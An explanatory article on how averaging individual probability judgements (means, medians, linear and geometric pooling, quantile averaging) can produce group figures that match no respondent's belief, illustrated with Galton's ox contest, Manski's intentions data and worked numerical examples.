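# Averaging individual probability judgements, and when the average describes no one

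## Individual answers and group figures

Researchers who want to know what a group expects usually question each member separately and then combine the answers into a group statistic, which is a single number or curve. This statistic may not match what anyone in the group believes, though readers tend to take it as what "the experts" or "the public" believe.

In two groups of one hundred people, each person estimates the probability that a certain bill will pass this year. In the first group, everyone says 50%. In the second, fifty people say 10% and fifty say 90%. The average is 50% in both groups, but it matches every answer in the first and is 40 points away from every answer in the second. Someone who sees only the average cannot tell which group it came from.

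Each of these answers is a probability judgement, a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) that states how likely a person thinks an event is. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people. The median is the middle answer when they are listed in ascending order. The divided group has no single middle answer, since the fiftieth is 10% and the fifty-first is 90%. Dietrich and List (2026) explain in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that such cases need a convention, such as taking the lower of the two or allowing any value between them. The common choice, the halfway point, again gives 50%, but if one of the people who answered 10% leaves, the median jumps to 90%, while the mean rises only to 50.4%. With outlying answers, the mean is the less stable of the two, since one absurd guess can move it a long way without changing the median.

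Even when everyone in a group answers 50%, they may not all think the event is as likely as not, because people also say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. *What can we learn from the fifties?* examined three waves of a US expectations survey from 1999 to 2001 and found that at least 65% of the "50%" answers conveyed no information.

A cumulative curve can express a person's whole judgement about an unknown quantity or date, which a single number cannot. For each value, the curve gives the probability that the outcome is at or below that value. Someone judging an animal's weight might put 10% on 1,100 pounds or less, 50% on 1,200 or less and 90% on 1,300 or less. The curve through those points rises from 0% to 100%, and it is steeper when the person is more certain.

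### Three kinds of data

What a group statistic can show about individuals depends first on whether the researchers collected a yes or no, a single probability, or a whole distribution from each person.

The share of people in a sample who answer yes to a question is the probability of picking one of them at random, but it can be mistaken for a measure of each person's uncertainty. *Modeling Human Decision-making* (Aerts, Sassoli de Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a sample of 100 people in which 21 say that they smoke. The chance of picking a smoker from this sample is 0.21, but that figure doesn't describe how unsure anyone is about whether they smoke.

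The same holds when the question concerns an uncertain future. In *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, the economist Charles Manski (1989) assumed for the sake of argument that people know their own chances and answer "yes" whenever the event seems more likely than not. If everyone puts the chance at 51%, everyone answers "yes". Each "yes" stands for a probability between one half and 1, and each "no" for one between 0 and one half. So if a share *p* of the group says "yes", the mean probability can lie anywhere from *p*/2 to (1 + *p*)/2. That range is 50 percentage points wide however many people answer. Asking people for their probabilities instead would allow the mean to be calculated directly.

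Manski applied this to a dispute about births. In a US survey 40.5% of women said at the end of 1970 that they intended to have more children, and over the next five years 34.0% had more. Two demographers had thought the gap needed explaining, perhaps by hard times that the women failed to foresee. But a "yes" share of 40.5% is compatible with a mean probability anywhere between about 20% and 70%, so the 34.0% is not evidence that the women misjudged their chances. However, of the women who said that they intended to have their next child within two years, only 41% did. At least half should have if "yes" meant "more likely than not" and the women had judged their chances correctly. The share of "yes" answers is therefore hard to turn into a belief even if we assume that "yes" means "more likely than not", and that assumption sometimes fails.

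Verbal scales have a similar problem. In a March 2025 survey reported by the technology news site TechSpot, 76% of 475 AI researchers said that adding computing power and data to existing models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or surpass human cognition. The 76% is a share of respondents, so it doesn't imply that the researchers gave the idea a 24% chance. One who thought 5% and one who thought 30% could both have ticked "unlikely". In a later review, *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations* (2017), Manski cites evidence that people differ substantially in how they interpret such phrases, and adds that the same person may use a phrase differently for different events.

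Some readers confuse vote shares with probabilities. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an invented Senate race, either as a candidate's expected share of the vote, as the candidate's chance of winning, or as both. The two numbers can differ widely. In this experiment, a projected 55% of the vote corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. When asked for both numbers, 38% of participants gave the same figure for each. This includes the 17% of all participants who answered 50% to both, which is correct for an even race. The confusion is clearer among participants shown only a chance of winning, 8.6% of whom gave a vote share within a percentage point of that number. Among participants shown only a vote share, 0.6% gave a chance of winning within a point of the probability that corresponded to it.

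It is much better to collect one probability from each person. The mean is then a mean of beliefs, and anyone with the full list can see whether it came from the unanimous group or the divided one. For a yes/no event, a person's probability of "yes" gives their whole distribution, because the probability of "no" is the remainder.

When people forecast a quantity, the average of their distributions does not show how much of its spread comes from disagreement (how far people's central estimates or probabilities differ from one another) and how much comes from within-person uncertainty (how spread out each person's own distribution is). Suppose that in one group of ten forecasters, five are certain that next year's inflation will be 1% and five are certain it will be 3%. In a second group of ten, each forecaster thinks 1% and 3% are equally likely. Both groups have the same average distribution,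 with half the probability on 1% and half on 3%. The spread comes entirely from disagreement in the first group and entirely from within-person uncertainty in the second. To tell these apart, one has to look at each person's whole distribution before averaging.

Clones are respondents who all have the same probability of giving each answer, though their actual answers may differ by chance. The term comes from "cognitive clones" in *Quantum cognition goes beyond-quantum* (Aerts, Sassoli de Bianchi and colleagues, 2018). In a large group of clones, the share who give an answer comes close to each member's own probability of giving it. Heterogeneous respondents differ in their beliefs or in their probabilities of giving each answer. If half of a heterogeneous group says "yes", the group may consist of people who would always say "yes" and people who never would.

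### Four meanings of "describes"

People who say that an average describes a group may mean that someone in the group holds that number, or that most members are near it. They may be making the weaker claim that one person could hold it, together with whatever else the group reports, without self-contradiction. Others mean only that the average is the best estimate to act on.

Readers seem to take a claim about a group as a claim about most of its members. In *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions*, McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) gave 588 laypeople and 244 researchers a typical write-up of a psychology experiment. It reported group averages and concluded that "people judged" one thing morally better than another. Asked what percentage of the experiment's participants "people" referred to, most respondents in both groups thought it meant a majority, which averages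 alone cannot establish.

In the nineteenth century, the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet used the chest measurements of 5,738 Scottish soldiers to popularise the arithmetic mean through the figure of the "average man". The statistician Simon Raper, writing in *Significance*, objects that Quetelet applied a property of a group to an individual, if only an ideal one. Raper's best example is itself a probability. One historian estimates that 1% to 2% of the world's population died violently between 1914 and 2014. Hardly anyone faced that average risk, which is too high for people who lived in peaceful times and far too low for those caught in the world wars.

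Coherence is easy to satisfy when a group reports only one figure, since a single person could think that a bill has a 50% chance. It is harder to satisfy when the group reports several connected figures. Dietrich and List imagine three experts who each estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and total output (GDP). All three agree that GDP is the product of the other two, and each expert's estimates follow that rule.

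| | GDP per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) | Product of the first two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion | 2,756 billion |
| Mean | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion | 3,090 billion |

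Neither the three medians nor the three means satisfy the multiplication rule of probability. This is odder for the medians, because each one is some expert's actual estimate, yet no one could coherently hold all three.

Whether an average is good to act on depends on the world as well as on the group. An insurer who can't tell which half of the divided hundred knows better might sensibly treat the bill as a 50% risk, although none of the hundred agrees. If the fifty at 90% have read the bill and counted the votes, and the rest have not, then 50% is a poor guide. A median is guaranteed to be closer to the truth than about half the estimates, as *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) explains, because the truth lies on one side of the median (or exactly on it) and every estimate on the other side is further away. But the median can still be far from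 the truth if the whole group is badly wrong.

### Galton's ox

A famous group estimate shows how much these meanings can differ. In 1906, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth, England, could pay sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh after a butcher had slaughtered and dressed it. The statistician Francis Galton later borrowed the entry cards, discarded thirteen as defective or illegible, and analysed the remaining 787. The entrants included butchers and farmers, as well as people who, Galton wrote in *Vox Populi* (1907), probably went by "their own fancies".

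Galton published a median guess of 1,207 pounds for an ox that he said weighed 1,198. Both numbers are slightly wrong but still circulate, including in Dietrich and List. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked the worksheets and the organiser's letter and found that the ox weighed 1,197 pounds and the median guess was 1,208. Galton had copied the weight down wrongly and then, apparently while trying to fix the sum, changed the wrong figure. The mean guess, which he gave only in a later letter after a reader asked for it, was 1,197 pounds, exactly the ox's weight.

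The mean guess of 1,197 pounds was the best possible estimate that day, but it describes the entrants much less well. The guesses ran from under 1,000 pounds to over 1,400. Only one person guessed 1,197, and according to Wallis, no other guess was immediately next to it. The middle half of the guesses lay between 1,162 and 1,236 pounds, so about half the entrants came within about 40 pounds of the mean. Whether most people were near it depends on whether 40 pounds counts as near. McManus and colleagues therefore doubt that "people judged the ox's weight perfectly" is a fair report of what happened.

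The entrants would not have voted for the mean either. Galton preferred the median on democratic grounds, because a majority would reject any other figure as too high or too low. The winning card ranked 353rd from lowest to highest, so 434 of the 787 entrants, or 55%, guessed above 1,197. Under Galton's principle, this majority would have rejected the correct answer as too low.

One contest proves little about crowds in general. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* lists the ox contest among the anecdotes that have supplied much of the evidence for the wisdom of crowds. The mean might easily have missed by 11 pounds, as the median did.

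Galton also drew the guesses as a curve, with the percentage of entrants along one axis and the weight along the other. Turned on its side, it looks just like a cumulative curve, with 5% of the guesses at or below 1,074 pounds, a quarter at or below 1,162, and 95% at or below 1,293. The percentages are shares of entrants, so they give the chance that a card drawn at random from the pile bears a guess below some weight. Galton explained the spread in the same way, in terms of a card "picked at random". The curve doesn't show how sure any entrant was, because each wrote down a single weight, whether they were a butcher confident to within five pounds or a visitor with no idea.

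## Theory: what each way of averaging keeps and loses

Galton had one guess from each entrant, so he only had to choose between the mean and the median. People who combine probabilities can average the probabilities themselves, the odds, or the dates by which each person's probability reaches a given level. These methods can give very different results, and each loses different information about the respondents.

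### The formulas

Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, imagine three epidemiologists who estimate the probability that the world will eradicate polio by 2030. Anya says 20%, Bon says 60% and Carys says 70%. The linear pool is a weighted sum of such answers:

linear pool = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Here *p*₁ is the first person's probability, *w*₁ is that person's weight, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the epidemiologists' linear pool is 50%. If Carys mostly studies other diseases and so gets half as much weight as each of the others, the pool is 46%. The median is 60%, which is Bon's answer.

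The geometric mean of odds starts from each person's odds *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*), the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. It multiplies the odds of all *n* people and takes the *n*th root:

pooled odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

Anya's odds are 0.25, Bon's are 1.5 and Carys's are about 2.33. Their product is 0.875, the cube root of that is about 0.956, and the pooled probability is 48.9%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same result, so many people call the method "averaging log odds". The pooled probability is close to the linear pool when all the answers are moderate, but not when some are near 0% or 100%, because on the log-odds scale the step from 1% to 0.1% is about as large as the step from 50% to 9%.

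The geometric mean of odds has a more general version for questions with more than two possible outcomes, usually called geometric pooling. This method takes the geometric mean of people's probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. For a yes/no question, it gives the same result as the geometric mean of odds.

When each person supplies a whole cumulative curve, there are two directions in which to average. Let *F*ᵢ(*t*) be person *i*'s probability that the event happens by date *t*, and let *Q*ᵢ(*u*) be the date by which that person's probability reaches *u*. The linear pool fixes a date and averages the probabilities, while quantile averaging fixes a probability and averages the dates:

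linear pool: *F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

quantile average: *Q*(*u*) = [*Q*₁(*u*) + … + *Q*ₙ(*u*)] / *n*

Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, call averaging probabilities "vertical" and averaging quantiles "horizontal", after the direction in which each method averages the curves on a graph. Quantile averaging is over a century old, and the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) also calls it "Vincentization", after a 1912 work by Vincent.

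### One event, two dates

Suppose one person expects an event around 2035 and another around 2065. Each has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 5 years, so each gives a 68% chance that the event will fall within 5 years of their central date. The linear pool has a mean of 2050, two humps, and a standard deviation of about 15.8 years. The quantile average has a single hump at 2050 and a standard deviation of 5 years. Every percentile of the second person's curve comes 30 years after the same percentile of the first person's, so averaging them moves the first curve 15 years later without changing its shape.

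| | By 2040 | Between 2045 and 2055 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person expecting 2035 | 84% | 2.3% | nearly 100% |
| Person expecting 2065 | nearly 0% | 2.3% | 16% |
| Linear pool | 42% | 2.3% | 58% |
| Quantile average | 2.3% | 68% | 98% |

Both averages are centred on 2050, which neither person thinks likely. The linear pool keeps their agreement that the decade around 2050 is very unlikely. Its curve is 45 times as high at 2035 as at 2050, so a reader who sees the whole curve can tell that the mean is an unlikely date. The quantile average loses that agreement and gives the same decade a 68% chance.

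The linear pool's median is also 2050, but a small change in the group can move it by years, because the pool's cumulative probability rises only from 48.9% to 51.1% between 2045 and 2055. If the person expecting 2035 had 51% of the weight instead of 50%, the median would fall to 2045.

The humps are an unreliable sign of disagreement. An even mix of two normal curves with the same standard deviation has two humps only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. If both people were less certain, with standard deviations of 15 years or more, the same 30-year disagreement would produce a single hump at 2050.

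The pool's standard deviation of 15.8 years is partly due to each person's uncertainty and partly due to the gap between them. To separate the two, pick one of *n* people at random and draw a date *T* from that person's distribution, which has mean *m*ᵢ and variance *s*ᵢ². Dates drawn in this way follow the linear pool, and the pool's mean *m* is the average of the individual means. The distance from a date to the pool's mean is

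*T* − *m* = (*T* − *m*ᵢ) + (*m*ᵢ − *m*)

Squaring this and averaging over person *i*'s dates gives *s*ᵢ² + (*m*ᵢ − *m*)². The cross term disappears because *T* − *m*ᵢ averages to zero. Averaging over all the people then gives

total variance = mean within-person variance + variance of the means

In the example, the mean within-person variance is 5² = 25. Each person's mean is 15 years from 2050, so the variance of the means is 15² = 225. The total is 250, and its square root is about 15.8. Disagreement therefore accounts for 90% of the pool's variance. The formula holds for distributions of any shape, but as with the two groups of inflation forecasters, a reader can't tell from the total alone how much of it comes from disagreement.

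When everyone's curve is normal, the quantile average is also normal, and its standard deviation is the mean of the individual standard deviations, however far apart their estimates are. If the second person moved their date from 2065 to 2165, the quantile average would move to 2100, but its standard deviation would still be 5 years. Its spread therefore reflects the typical person's uncertainty and none of the disagreement between people. The two methods always give the same mean, as *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows, and the quantile average has the lower variance.

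Whether the narrower curve makes a better forecast depends on whether the people are calibrated or overconfident. If they are calibrated, meaning that events to which they give a probability of *x*% happen about *x*% of the time, the linear pool will be too wide, which is the usual argument for averaging quantiles. But if they are overconfident, their curves are already too narrow, and the quantile average will be too. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* reports that the statistical accuracy of the quantile average would be rejected at the 5% level in 28 of 49 studies of expert judgement. Taylor and Meng find the evidence mixed across applications and propose a compromise, averaging along a sloping line and using past data to choose the angle. In their example, with two normal curves three standard deviations apart, the average has two humps only when the line is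 within about five degrees of vertical.

### A link that nobody believes in

The linear pool can also imply a belief that no one in the group holds. Suppose two people each regard events A and B as independent, meaning that learning whether one happened would not change their probability for the other. One person gives each event a 10% chance, and the other gives each 90%. The chance that both events happen is then 10% × 10% = 1% for the first person and 90% × 90% = 81% for the second, which the linear pool averages to 41%. But the pool also gives A and B 50% each, and if they were independent the chance of both would be 25%, so the pool treats them as dependent.

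In the pool, then, A and B are strongly linked. If A happens, the probability of B rises from 50% to 41/50 = 82%. Neither person believes the two events are linked, but the link would make sense to an outsider who thinks that one of the two people is right about both events and has no idea which. If A happens, the outsider should become 90% confident that the more optimistic person is right, which makes the probability of B 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%. The link comes entirely from the outsider's uncertainty about whom to trust.

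Elkin and Pettigrew give a theorem implying that this problem is the norm. When two people both regard A and B as independent, the events stay independent in their linear pool only if one person has all the weight or the two agree on the probability of at least one event. Geometric pooling keeps A and B independent in this example, because the four possible combinations (both events, only A, only B, neither) each have a geometric mean of 9%, which rescales to 25%. But no geometric rule that gives weight to more than one person preserves independence in every case.

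Anyone who multiplies pooled survey figures to get the chance of a chain of events runs into this problem. These two respondents, asked directly, put the chance of A-and-B at 1% and 81%, which average to 41%, but multiplying their pooled figures for A and B gives 25%.

### What the axioms require

Since at least the 1960s, researchers have compared pooling rules by listing axioms, conditions that a good rule might meet. One axiom, unanimity preservation, requires that if everyone gives an event the same probability, the pool does too. Another, eventwise independence, requires that the pooled probability of an event depend only on people's probabilities for that event. As Elkin and Pettigrew report, Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that any rule that meets both axioms and always produces coherent probabilities is a linear pool.

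An example from the blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* shows how other rules fail. Exactly one of three events must happen. One expert gives them 50%, 25% and 25%, another gives 25%, 50% and 25%, and a third gives 25%, 25% and 50%. The linear pool gives each event a probability of one third. The geometric mean of odds, calculated separately for each event, gives about 32.5%, so the three probabilities add up to only 97.4%.

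One reply is to pool all three outcomes and rescale, as geometric pooling does, which brings each event back to a third. But then the figure for the first event depends on whether anyone asked about the other two, which breaks eventwise independence. Rescaling can also break unanimity. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine two people who both put the chance of no rain at 50%. One gives heavy rain a sixth and light rain a third, and the other reverses these. Geometric pooling over the three outcomes gives about 51.5% for no rain, although both people said 50%. If they had answered only "rain or no rain", the pooled figure would be 50%.

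Geometric pooling has the advantage of satisfying external Bayesianity, an axiom that requires the same result whether people update on new evidence and then pool, or pool first and then update the pooled figure. Suppose that two people give a hypothesis 20% and 80%, and a test then produces a result that both consider four times as likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Updating by Bayes' rule multiplies their odds by four, which raises their probabilities to 50% and 94.1%. The linear pool of these is 72.1%. Pooling linearly before the test gives 50%, which the same update raises to 80%. The geometric mean of odds gives 80% in either order.

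A rule can satisfy unanimity, eventwise independence and external Bayesianity together only if it makes one person a dictator. The first two properties force the rule to be linear, and a theorem from Madansky (1964) shows that a linear pool with fixed weights satisfies the third only if one person has all the weight.

Elkin and Pettigrew don't think this is a devastating objection to the linear pool, because evidence about the world is often also evidence about the people. Suppose two equally expert racegoers, Daniel and Fang, disagree about yesterday's race. Daniel thinks it very likely that the horse Sugar won, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. When the newspaper reports that Sugar won, Daniel's record becomes better than Fang's. It seems natural to give Daniel more weight from then on, but external Bayesianity would keep their weights the same.

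Raiffa (1968) showed that a linear pool updates consistently if each person's weight changes in proportion to the probability they had given to the evidence. In the earlier example, suppose the test result has an 80% chance of appearing if the hypothesis is true and a 20% chance if it's false. The person who gave the hypothesis 20% would then have given the result a 32% probability, and the other person would have given it 68%. With these as the new weights, the pool is 0.32 × 50% + 0.68 × 94.1% = 80%, the same as pooling before updating. External Bayesianity is therefore desirable for groups whose members' weights should stay fixed, but not for groups whose members' predictions are still being tested.

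The result also depends on who sees the evidence. If everyone sees the same test, geometric pooling works provided the weights add up to 1, as *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) points out. With a larger total, the pooled odds would change by more than anyone's own odds did. If each person has private evidence, any kind of average can be badly wrong. Suppose two people start at 50% and each finds independent evidence that takes them to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Their combined evidence supports odds of 16 to 1, or 94.1%, but the linear pool, the median and the geometric mean all give 80%.

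Even the direction of the correction can depend on the probabilities the experts started from, which their answers don't reveal. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who both say 25% after studying independent evidence. If they both started at 50%, each has found evidence against the event, and the right combined figure is 10%. If they both started at 10%, each has found evidence for it, and the right figure is 50%.

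Private evidence can also justify a figure that nobody in the group believes. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, describe two people who want to know how often a bent coin lands heads. They start with no view. One then sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. Their distributions peak at 70% and 30%, and the linear pool has two humps, like the pool of 2035 and 2065. But together they have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses, so the best distribution has a single hump at 50%. Geometric pooling puts the hump in the right place but makes it too wide, as if they had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses.

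The same could be true of the two dates. Geometric pooling of those two distributions gives a normal curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of 5 years, the same as the quantile average. That may be a good forecast if each person's date summarises half of a common body of data, but it's a very bad one if they disagree about how the world works and one of them is right. The two curves look the same either way.

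### Arithmetic against geometric

Suppose one expert gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%. The odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 999, and their geometric mean is about 1 to 95, which is a probability of 1.04%. Forecasters disagree about which mean to use, and a fivefold difference is large enough to change a decision.

Supporters of the geometric mean object that the arithmetic mean barely responds to very small probabilities. If the second expert said 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the arithmetic mean would only fall from 5.05% to 5.005%, while the geometric mean would fall from 1.04% to 0.33%. If that expert has inside information, a tenfold change in their answer ought to matter.

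*Average probabilities, not log odds* replies that an extreme probability need not reflect strong evidence. Two experts might estimate the chance that the next 20 flips of a coin will produce one particular sequence. An expert who thinks the coin is fair will say about one in a million. If the other says 10%, that expert is claiming to know something remarkable about the coin, even though 10% is the more moderate number. The post also warns about unreliable sources. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so one person in a large group can't move the arithmetic mean very far, but one careless answer can move the average of log odds by any amount because log odds have no limits.

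A single answer of 0% makes the product of the odds zero, so the geometric mean is 0% even if 99 other people say 50%. If someone else answers 100%, the geometric mean is undefined. The usual remedy is to replace zeros with a small number, but in a small group the result depends heavily on which number is used. If one person says 50% and the other 0%, replacing the zero with 0.1% gives a pooled probability of 3.1%, and replacing it with one in a million gives 0.1%.

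Sometimes, though, one person's 0% should be enough to rule a possibility out. In another of Pettigrew and Weisberg's examples, someone tosses a coin twice. One person sees that the first toss is heads, and another sees that the second is tails. Each gives 0% to the sequences they have ruled out. Together they know that the sequence is heads then tails, and geometric pooling over the four sequences gives it 100%. The linear pool gives it only a third, and gives the other two thirds to sequences that one of them knows are impossible. But as Pettigrew and Weisberg observe, people who could report a probability for every sequence could more easily say what they saw.

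The choice of average can also change a decision. Suppose someone can take a certain £10 or a gamble that pays £500 if the event happens. The gamble is worth £25.25 with the arithmetic mean of 5.05%, and about £5.20 with the geometric mean. Those who favour the arithmetic mean take the gamble, since it's worth £50 if the first expert is right and 50p if the second is, which averages £25.25. They find the geometric mean harder to accept as the stakes rise. If the prize were £500,000 and the second expert said one in a billion, the geometric mean would still value the gamble at about £5, even though one of the two experts thinks it's worth £50,000.

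The arithmetic mean also has a problem when the quantity of interest is not proportional to the probability. Suppose two experts estimate an institution's annual risk of collapse at 10% and 0.1%. At a constant annual risk *p*, the expected lifespan is 1/*p* years, so the experts expect 10 years and 1,000 years, which average to 505. But the arithmetic mean of their risk estimates, 5.05%, implies about 20 years, and the geometric mean of the odds, equivalent to a 1.04% risk, implies about 96. A constant risk that gives 505 years is 0.198%, the harmonic mean of the two estimates.

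A defender of the arithmetic mean can answer that 5.05% is the correct risk for the first year only, and that the mistake was to apply it to every year, since neither expert believed in a constant risk of 5.05%. If one of the experts is right, each year of survival is evidence for the one who said 0.1%. After 20 years without a collapse, the probability that the pessimist is right has fallen from 50% to 11%, and the risk for the next year is about 1.2%. Averaging the experts' whole distributions of lifespans, rather than their annual risks, accounts for this and gives an expected lifespan of 505 years.

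All of these defences of the arithmetic mean assume that one expert is right and nobody knows which. In a reply to *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a commenter simulated a different situation, in which each expert follows news about an event, stops at a random moment and reports a calibrated probability. Experts who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme answers. Averaging log odds, which gives extreme answers more influence, beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings.

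Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out which rule is exactly right for each way two answers might arise. The arithmetic mean is right when the answers describe alternative cases. For example, a question about "Cambridge" might be equally likely to mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If the probability of "yes" is 30% for one and 80% for the other, the correct figure is 55%. Multiplying the odds is right when the people have independent evidence and started from 50%.

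Tammet and colleagues describe a case where averaging log odds is correct, although *Average probabilities, not log odds* states that it never is. Two people with independent evidence both exaggerate by doubling their log odds, so someone whose evidence supports odds of 4 to 1 reports 16 to 1. Averaging the reported log odds halves each one and adds the halves together, which gives exactly the right answer.

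They also simulated a bettor who divides their money according to the pooled probability, to measure how much using the wrong rule reduces growth. Where the two sources had independent evidence, the bettor lost 21% of the best achievable growth rate by using the arithmetic mean. Where the arithmetic mean was right, using the geometric mean lost only about 3%, but multiplying the odds made the bettor lose money. With two answers, all three rules give probabilities on the same side of 50%, so the choice of rule doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know whether the event is more likely than not.

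Settling the dispute therefore requires knowing how the experts arrived at 10% and 0.1%, which survey respondents are rarely asked. Neither mean describes either expert well. The arithmetic mean, about 5%, is half the higher answer and about 50 times the lower one. The geometric mean, about 1%, is about a tenth of the higher answer and ten times the lower one.

### The case for the median

The arithmetic and geometric means differ because the first averages probabilities and the second averages log odds. With an odd number of people, the median is the same on both scales, since converting probabilities to log odds doesn't change their order. Dietrich and List (2026) defend the median with a general argument of this kind. If it's arbitrary whether experts rate earthquakes on a linear or a logarithmic scale, their average rating has no meaning apart from the chosen scale. The median requires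 only that answers can be ordered, so it also works for verbal answers such as "unlikely" and "likely", which have no average. With only two answers, such as 10% and 0.1%, the median loses this advantage because every number between them is equally a median.

The median also gives people less reason to exaggerate. Carys thinks polio eradication is 70% likely. If she says 100% to raise the group's figure, the mean of the three epidemiologists' answers rises from 50% to 60%, but the median stays at 60%. Anya can lower the mean to 43% by answering 0%, but the median still doesn't move. Dietrich and List prove that nobody can bring the median closer to their honest answer by giving a false one.

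Their third argument concerns accuracy. If people judge independently, and each has less than a 50% chance of overestimating the true value and less than a 50% chance of underestimating it, the probability that the median is exactly right rises towards 100% as the group grows. Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic, because people share evidence and can all be misled by it. Under weaker assumptions, which allow for shared influences and require only a tendency to be competent, larger groups still do better, but their reliability typically levels off below 100%.

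The median does poorly, however, on connected questions. For the three experts who gave 50%, 25% and 25% to three exclusive events in different orders, the median is 25% for each event. These medians add up to 75%, although one of the events must happen. In the same example, the total was 97.4% with the geometric mean of odds and 100% with the linear pool.

This weakness is hard to repair. Dietrich and List prove that when three or more questions constrain one another, no rule can meet six modest conditions together. The rule must accept any set of consistent answers, produce consistent answers, treat all people equally, and favour neither side when the group splits between two sets of answers. It must also settle each question using only the answers to that question, and its result must not change when someone switches to the group's answer. They consider the last two conditions the easiest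 to give up. But any rule without them is open to manipulation, so a group that insists on the other four can't rule out strategic answers.

The median can also hide a large minority. If 51 people in a group of 100 give a disaster a 0.1% chance and 49 give it 10%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 5%. The median describes more people than the mean, which matches nobody's estimate. But someone who used the median to decide whether to insure against the disaster would be ignoring the estimates of almost half the group.

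One way to keep much of what is good about the median and still get consistent answers is to use it only when people fall in the same order on every question, meaning that anyone who gives a higher answer than someone else on one question never gives a lower answer than that person on another. The same person is then in the middle on every question, and the median is that person's complete set of answers. Cumulative curves that never cross have this property. If a third person joined the two with dates of 2035 and 2065, and expected the event around 2040 with the same standard deviation of 5 years, the median curve would be the third person's entire curve. Taking medians of probabilities or of dates would give the same curve, a result that *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proves under certain conditions. If the third person were much less certain than the others, the curves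 would cross, and the median curve would follow different people at different dates.

The other way is to take medians only for some basic questions and calculate the rest. In Dietrich and List's example of three economic forecasts, the group would calculate GDP by multiplying its median output per worker by its median number of workers, and ignore the median GDP estimate. The result depends on which questions the group treats as basic. If it started instead from the median GDP and the median number of workers, it would calculate output per worker as about 111,500 euros, which none of the three experts estimated.

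## Theory: when respondents can be treated as identical

The mean, the median and other pooling rules start from a probability for each person. When researchers have only one yes or no from each person, they often treat the share of "yes" answers as a typical person's probability of saying "yes", which is safe only if the respondents are identical.

Researchers often pool answers because they have too few from each person to do anything else. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, a meta-analysis of experiments on logical reasoning, points out that researchers who pool answers implicitly assume that participants don't differ.

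### Individuals and the collective participant

In their paper on "cognitive clones", Aerts and colleagues distinguish two levels of description. The individual level covers what happens when one person considers a question and answers it. The collective level covers the statistics of everyone's answers, which they attribute to a "collective participant", an imagined single respondent whose answer probabilities equal the frequencies found in the whole group. If person *i* says "yes" with probability *p*ᵢ, the collective participant says "yes" with probability

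*m* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

They divide answering into two steps. A person may first recall or receive information, which changes how they see the question in a predictable way. If the answer is still open, the person settles it by a process that nobody could predict with certainty, even in principle. Some questions involve only one step and some involve both.

Answering "Are you a smoker?" requires only recall. Each respondent already knows their answer, so their probability of saying "yes" is either 0 or 1. Identical respondents would all give the same answer, so any share of "yes" answers between 0% and 100% shows that the respondents differ. In a mixed group, the collective participant's answer is unpredictable even though each member's answer is certain.

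The question "Are you for or against the use of nuclear energy?" can involve only the second step if nobody in the group has thought about the matter before, so that each person forms an opinion while answering. Aerts and colleagues suggest that people of the same sex, age group and cultural background might then be clones, at least approximately. If some of the group don't know what nuclear energy is, the probabilities are likely to differ from person to person.

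Both steps occur if the interviewer first asks, "Have you ever heard of Chernobyl's disaster?" In a homogeneous group, everyone might say yes, and the word "disaster" might then lower everyone's probability of favouring nuclear energy by the same amount. They would still be clones, with a new shared probability. But if only half of them hear the question, or if it affects some more than others, they are no longer clones.

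However, similar backgrounds are weak evidence that people are clones. Two women of the same age from the same town may have opposite and completely settled views on nuclear energy. Whether people are clones depends on their individual probabilities, which can't be determined from a single round of answers.

### One answer from each person

Suppose a researcher draws people at random from a large population and asks each of them one yes/no question. Before the draw, the next respondent could be anyone, so the chance that the next answer is "yes" is the average of everyone's probabilities, which is *m*. Different people answer separately, so the chance of any particular sequence of *n* answers containing *k* "yes" answers is

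*m*ᵏ(1 − *m*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The individual probabilities affect this formula only through their mean. If *m* is 0.5, any set of answers is as likely when everyone has a probability of 0.5 as when half the population always says "yes" and the other half never does. The answers therefore can't show which is true, and more respondents would only make the estimate of *m* more precise.

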